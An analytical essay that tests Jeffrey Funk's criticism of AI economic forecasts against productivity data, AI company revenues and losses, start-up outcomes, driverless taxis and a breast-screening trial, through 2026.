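A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. It is also a poor guide to who will publish a high number. The totals from PwC and Goldman Sachs fall between Acemoglu's GDP gain of about 1.1% and the 18% from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Yet three of these four economists are professors, and Baily is at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Professors can have incentives too, and Funk names Brynjolfsson's bestsellers as part of the hype, but these forecasts depend far more on assumptions about how much work AI can do than on who employs the forecaster.

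People can also be sincerely wrong. In the Mind Matters interview, Funk recalled being part of the AI hype of the 1980s. He believed robots would take over the world and expected many of the things that still excite people today to arrive by 1990, because his professors had told him so.

The public can overestimate AI's economic value even if forecasters make no systematic error. Suppose a dozen economists produce estimates spread evenly from 1% to 15%, and the true figure is 8%. If news sites report only the highest two, readers will think experts expect nearly twice the true figure.

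Funk has interests too. He is a consultant, has written a guide to spotting and exploiting investment bubbles, and is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, which raises money for work on AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The centre belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank, and its purpose gives it a reason to welcome doubts about AI. These interests don't refute Funk's calculations, just as McKinsey's consulting business doesn't refute McKinsey's.

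### Keeping score

Funk's main remedy is for academics and the media to regularly score old forecasts, including their own. He expects forecasters to be more careful if they know someone will check. The example he follows is an assessment of 100 inventions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" by 2000 in their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded.

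In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that they used a five-point scale and that a prediction passed if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% passed. Widespread business use of computers was among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95% to come true, although their wording leaves some doubt.

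This supports Funk's suspicion of confident forecasts, but it is less useful against forecasts about AI. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct. Kay (1998) likewise thought in *The future is not what it used to be* that projecting past trends from 1966 would have exaggerated progress in almost every field but understated it in electronics.

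However, Albright's panel judged whether inventions had appeared, not what they had added to the economy. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of AI's contribution to GDP are predictions about effects. Wise also found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and that people who predicted no change did about as well as those who predicted change. Neither study compares consulting firms with other forecasters, so they give us reason to doubt long-range forecasts in general, but not to think that consultants' forecasts are especially high.

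Funk had already scored forecasts himself in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), where he looked up the market size of 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's Technology Review had chosen between 2001 and 2005. Only four had annual sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had missed smartphones, cloud computing and six other technologies that did. He attributed this mainly to habits of thought, because the editors had consulted university researchers, who favoured the scientific fields that they and their colleagues talked about. He gave little weight to financial incentives, which became central to his account two years later.

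His audit also shows how much a score can depend on the choices of the person keeping it:

- **The measure.** Market size leaves out most of the benefit to customers, and estimates of it vary widely. Funk's audit put big data above $100 billion, but five years later he and Vinsel put "big data/algorithms" at $46 billion.
- **The date.** Natural language processing, which Technology Review chose in 2001, counted as a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion. ChatGPT, which is built on it, came out five years after the audit. Funk's defence is that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true.
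- **The marker.** Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book Funk blames for starting the current wave of hype, claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right, according to the futurist's blog Andy Hinesight. Dan Luu, an outside assessor, put his accuracy at 7%.

Forecasts of AI's economic value are harder to check than any of these. McKinsey's estimates of potential value don't include a date, so no one can check whether the value arrived on time. PwC gave a date, but it compared the world economy of 2030 with the same economy without AI, and nobody will be able to measure the economy without AI.

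## How have the forecasts and Funk's own judgements held up?

American labour productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average since the late 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for the latest quarter, but 3.6% is an annualised rate, which assumes the quarter's pace lasts a whole year. Productivity grew about 0.9% in that quarter and about 1.2% over the three quarters before it. One strong quarter doesn't establish a new trend, and AI is only one of many things that affect productivity.

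### AI's share of the growth

In May 2026, Bank of America's economists put AI's contribution at 0.1% a year, as Lichtenberg reported in *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI* (2026). This figure was calculated rather than measured, although the article treats it as the result so far. The bank reused Acemoglu's numbers, except that it assumed labour was about half of all costs. That gives a gain of 0.66%, or about 0.07% a year over his ten-year period, which is probably where the 0.1% comes from. The estimate can't confirm Acemoglu's forecast because it is nearly the same forecast. The bank's claim that the effect could grow tenfold comes from Aghion's more optimistic inputs to the same kind of model.

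Economists who have looked for an effect of AI on productivity in the economy as a whole have not found one. In March 2026, Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs wrote that the bank still saw no "meaningful relationship" between AI adoption and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Among companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, however, the median gain was around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. Only 10% of management teams at S&P 500 companies gave such a figure. Companies with disappointing results had little reason to report them, so 30% is probably higher than the typical gain.

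A large productivity gain in two uses can easily be too small to notice in national figures. Suppose customer support and software development make up 5% of the country's labour costs, and a fifth of employers use AI for them. A 30% gain would then raise national productivity by 0.3% in total over several years. The true share may be no higher than a fifth, since Walker's note cites Census data showing that fewer than 20% of American establishments use AI for anything. Funk deserves some credit because customer service and programming were the two uses he took most seriously in 2023.

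In October, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also found no sign that AI was affecting productivity. He used the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. He wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside technology companies, according to Lichtenberg's *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026). Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven biggest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500.

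Flat margins are weak evidence against a benefit from AI, because competition can force companies to pass the whole benefit to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence. But productivity in the wider economy rose over the year, so these companies may not be representative.

### Buying AI and benefiting from it

Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* in Tom's Guide. The main reason is imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for the import, so GDP doesn't change. The Harvard economist Jason Furman had calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but his figure counts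 the investment without subtracting the imports.

Goldman expected AI spending to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2026. It estimated a larger effect from the stock market, with people whose AI shares had risen spending more and adding about 0.25% to GDP over the year to October. This boost depends on investors' expectations of AI and could reverse if shares fell, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

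Hatzius's "basically zero" therefore doesn't refute the forecasts by PwC and McKinsey, which were about the benefits of using AI. It doesn't refute Goldman Sachs's own forecast either, because the bank expected a measurable effect on American GDP only from 2027, rising to 0.4 percentage points of extra growth by 2034. The bank's economists associate productivity booms with adoption by half of businesses, and AI is still well short of that.

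Some evidence suggests that AI is affecting jobs. In March, Goldman found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI use and employment. By October, it found significantly slower job growth and higher unemployment in industries outside manufacturing that used AI more. If these industries produce as much as before with fewer people, their productivity will rise. But a correlation across industries can have other causes, such as companies cutting back after overhiring.

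### What the 2030 forecasts now require

If AI had added almost nothing to world output by the end of 2026, it would have to add about 3.3 percentage points to growth in each of the next four years to reach the 14% gain PwC forecast for 2030 (1.033⁴ ≈ 1.14). The world economy is growing at about 3.5% a year, so growth would have to nearly double for all four years.

| Forecast | Gain still needed | Extra growth needed each year |
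|---|---|---|
| PwC, main forecast | 14% by 2030 | 3.3 points |
| PwC, slowest uptake it tested | 10% by 2030 | 2.4 points |
| McKinsey, world economy | 15% by 2030 | 3.6 points |
| Accenture, United States | 35% by 2035 | 3.4 points |

Starting from zero may be too harsh, because companies were already using AI for advertising and recommendations before ChatGPT, and GDP doesn't capture quality improvements well, which matter a lot to PwC's total. But even if AI had already added 2% to world output, PwC's main forecast would still need AI to add 2.8 percentage points a year.

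Even optimists expect much less than the consultants did. Bank of America's tenfold increase would bring AI's contribution to growth to about one percentage point a year. If that began in January 2027, it would add about 4% by the end of 2030, less than a third of PwC's figure. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise American growth from 2% to 2.5%. About eight years after the forecasts, Funk wrote that few of the consultants' predictions had come true. That was premature, because the biggest totals weren't due until 2030, but those totals now look very unlikely to be reached.

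### Revenue, spending and losses

Funk has judged AI mainly by its revenue. In *AI Pessimists vs True Believers*, published by Mind Matters in November 2024, he compared generative AI revenue of about $17 billion a year with the $600 billion a year that David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had supposedly said was needed to justify investment in AI.

Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's investment must bring in over its whole life, not the revenue needed each year. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) takes the yearly pace of Nvidia's data centre chip sales, doubles it to cover buildings and other equipment, and doubles it again to allow for the profit margins of the cloud and AI companies. If companies invested the same amount every year, annual revenue would eventually have to reach that figure. Funk's annual version is therefore a reasonable long-run target,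 but it was the wrong standard for a single early year.

By July 2026, Cahn's figure had risen to $1.5 trillion, but revenue had grown faster. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Their combined annual pace of $108 billion is more than six times what Funk gave for the whole market two years earlier. Some of Anthropic's lead comes from how it accounts for sales through cloud companies. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach roughly estimated the whole market at $80 billion to $120 billion in 2026, which looks too low if two companies are already near the top of that range.

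Investment grew quickly too. In *Follow the Money*, Newton (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025, with $775 billion planned for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, yearly pace | $17 billion (whole market) | $108 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Cloud companies' capital spending on AI | $235 billion | $775 billion |
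| Revenue as a share of that spending | 7% | 14% |
| Spending minus revenue | $218 billion | $667 billion |
| Cahn's lifetime revenue for one year's investment | $600 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Years to earn it at the current pace | 35 | 14 |

Revenue now covers twice as large a share of spending, but the gap in dollars has tripled. Neither comparison is quite fair, because data centres last for years and cloud companies also use them for their own products. Fourteen years is still far too long to recover the cost of chips that soon become obsolete. If revenue doubled every year, cumulative revenue would pass $1.5 trillion in the fourth year, but by then it would also have to cover three more years of investment.

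Doubling is far from certain. Landymore reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target.

Funk distrusts annualised revenue. He argued in Mind Matters' *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways* (2026) that multiplying one month's revenue by twelve lets start-ups look bigger than they are, especially if they count free trials. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion allows a rough check. It equals $40 billion a year, well short of the annualised figure of $50 billion. But revenue had grown by 50% since the second quarter, and at that rate, revenue at the end of a quarter runs about 22% above the quarter's average. That gives about $49 billion a year, so growth explains almost the whole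 difference.

In the same article, Funk objected to circular financing, in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Such financing is a good reason to interpret Nvidia's sales cautiously, but it doesn't inflate what OpenAI's customers pay. He also described a scheme in which private equity firms give companies they own about $4 billion to buy OpenAI's software, while OpenAI pays the firms about $1.5 billion to distribute it. Even if OpenAI booked all $4 billion in one year, that would be a tenth of its revenue.

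Funk's concern about OpenAI's losses is better supported. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, more than its revenue. In *Why isn't the AI bubble 'Common Knowledge' and Pop?* (Mind Matters, 2026), he pointed out that Amazon, the usual example of a company that lost money before it succeeded, lost only $3 billion in total before becoming profitable. He argues that AI companies charge less than their costs, so their sales overstate what customers would pay for an unsubsidised product.

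Anthropic is the main evidence against this. Writing in Mind Matters in June, Funk repeated a claim that OpenAI was losing $1.69 for every dollar of revenue and that Anthropic had "similar losses". But in the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, while OpenAI lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue on the same basis. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares, so Anthropic may not have made a profit once those are counted. Even so, OpenAI's operating loss in that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

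### The internet comparison

Funk also argued that the AI bubble was much bigger than the internet bubble because internet users had spent about $1.5 trillion in 2000, in 2024 dollars. In February 2025, he and Gary Smith broke that spending down into $850 billion for internet subscriptions, $500 billion for e-commerce and the rest for 134 million personal computers, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Funk and Smith at MarketWatch*. They concluded that AI revenue was 50 times smaller.

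These are different kinds of revenue. The e-commerce figure includes the full price of every book and pair of shoes that people bought online. To count AI the same way, Funk and Smith would have to include everything people buy with the help of a chatbot. People also bought computers for many reasons besides the internet.

Subscriptions are the fairest comparison, but the figure of $850 billion for internet subscriptions in 2000 is hard to believe. About 400 million people used the internet that year, so each would have paid more than $2,000 in 2024 dollars. AOL, then the largest American provider, charged about $22 a month, or less than $500 a year in 2024 dollars. If every user in the world had paid AOL's price, the total would have been about $190 billion. Business connections would add to that, but many users shared an account or paid much less. The $190 billion is 11 times the AI revenue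 Funk gave for 2024, and less than twice the annual revenue pace that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in 2026. Funk and Smith badly exaggerated the gap between internet and AI revenue, and two years of AI growth have since closed most of the gap that did exist.

### What became of the start-ups

Six of the 40 start-ups in Funk's 2019 study show how widely their fortunes have differed:

| Start-up | Product | What happened |
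|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | Released ChatGPT in late 2022; $50 billion annualised revenue in November 2026, with heavy losses |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Passed $3 billion in annual revenue and made its first annual profit in the year to January 2024 |
| UiPath | Office automation | Went public in 2021 and passed $1 billion in annual revenue, but lost most of its market value |
| Tempus | Cancer tests and medical data | Went public in 2024, when it lost about as much as it took in |
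| Zymergen | Materials from engineered microbes | Went public in 2021, sold itself to a rival in 2022 for about $300 million, and went bankrupt in 2023 |
| Wave Computing | AI chips | Filed for bankruptcy in April 2020 |

Funk wrongly thought that OpenAI's practical products were a long way off. Three years later, the company released ChatGPT, which became one of the most widely used products in the world. Funk had assumed that a company working on basic tools would have to wait for others to turn them into applications, but OpenAI did so itself.

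Funk's broader conclusion, that large productivity gains were many years away, has held up for seven years. CrowdStrike's success doesn't count against it, because he had already treated cybersecurity as a cost of doing business online. UiPath fits his expectation of gradual gains from office automation quite well.

The six start-ups give less support to his proposal to judge such companies by their profits. CrowdStrike and Zymergen were both losing money in 2019, so an investor who looked only at losses could not have told which would grow into a large business and which would fail.

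### Driverless cars and breast screening

Funk and Smith had cited self-driving cars as a moonshot that the forecasts wrongly took for granted. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The technology still has trouble with unusual situations. California barred Waymo from freeways that month after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

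In his June article, Funk replies that people stand by to take over when a driverless car has a problem. How much this matters depends on how many cars each person looks after. If each person looks after one car, the company saves no labour, but if each looks after 20, it saves 95% of the drivers' time.

The small size of the driverless taxi business is a better argument for Funk. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year. At an illustrative $20 each, they would bring in $520 million, or about 0.002% of American GDP. Driverless taxis now work, but there are still far too few to affect a national forecast. Avoided injuries are also a large benefit, though they are mostly not counted in GDP.

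Health care, where Funk had found few start-ups, now has the kind of evidence he asked for. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists worked with AI. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, versus 73.8% with standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

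This is much stronger evidence than a company's claims about its own product, because it covers the accuracy of screening as well as the time it takes. But it doesn't support McKinsey's forecast that AI would cut health care costs by 5 to 9%, because reading mammograms is a tiny part of health spending.

The trial also complicates an argument that Funk and Smith made in MarketWatch in May 2025, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI is booming in every way except in productivity*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Funk and Smith replied that the number of American radiologists had since increased. The increase is a good answer to a forecast about jobs, but it is poor evidence about productivity, because hospitals can hire more radiologists to handle more scans even while AI helps each one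 do more.

Other parts of the May article have aged badly. Funk and Smith cited Microsoft's decision to slow or pause several data centres, but the industry's investment rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026. They also cited Microsoft researchers who found that language models struggled with debugging, which takes up most of a programmer's time. A year later, Cahn credited AI coding with giving data centres a clearer way to pay for themselves.

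### Funk's position in 2026

Funk has not softened his view of the investment boom. In January 2026, he sided with those who consider AI the biggest financial bubble of all time, and in February Funk (2026) warned readers not to "mistake excitement for big advances in productivity". In June, he pointed to large companies that were cutting back on excessive AI use, but wouldn't say whether the bubble was about to burst or the cutbacks were another false alarm. He accepts that AI probably helps many people with their own jobs, but argues that they can't tell from one job what AI will do for the whole economy.

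More investors now share Funk's worry about spending. Stringham (2026) notes in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* that a record net 38% of fund managers told Bank of America in November that companies were overinvesting in AI. Cahn, whose figures Funk has used since 2024, wrote the same month that capital spending had become unsustainable and that the fall in AI shares was probably only beginning.

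But Cahn draws a different conclusion about the technology. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), he wrote that the fundamentals of AI had "never been stronger", and listed chip design, hardware engineering and battery research among the areas where it had progressed rapidly in the previous six months. Cahn invests in AI start-ups, so he has a financial reason to be optimistic. Still, investors can pay too much for a technology that turns out to be very useful, as they did with the internet in 2000.
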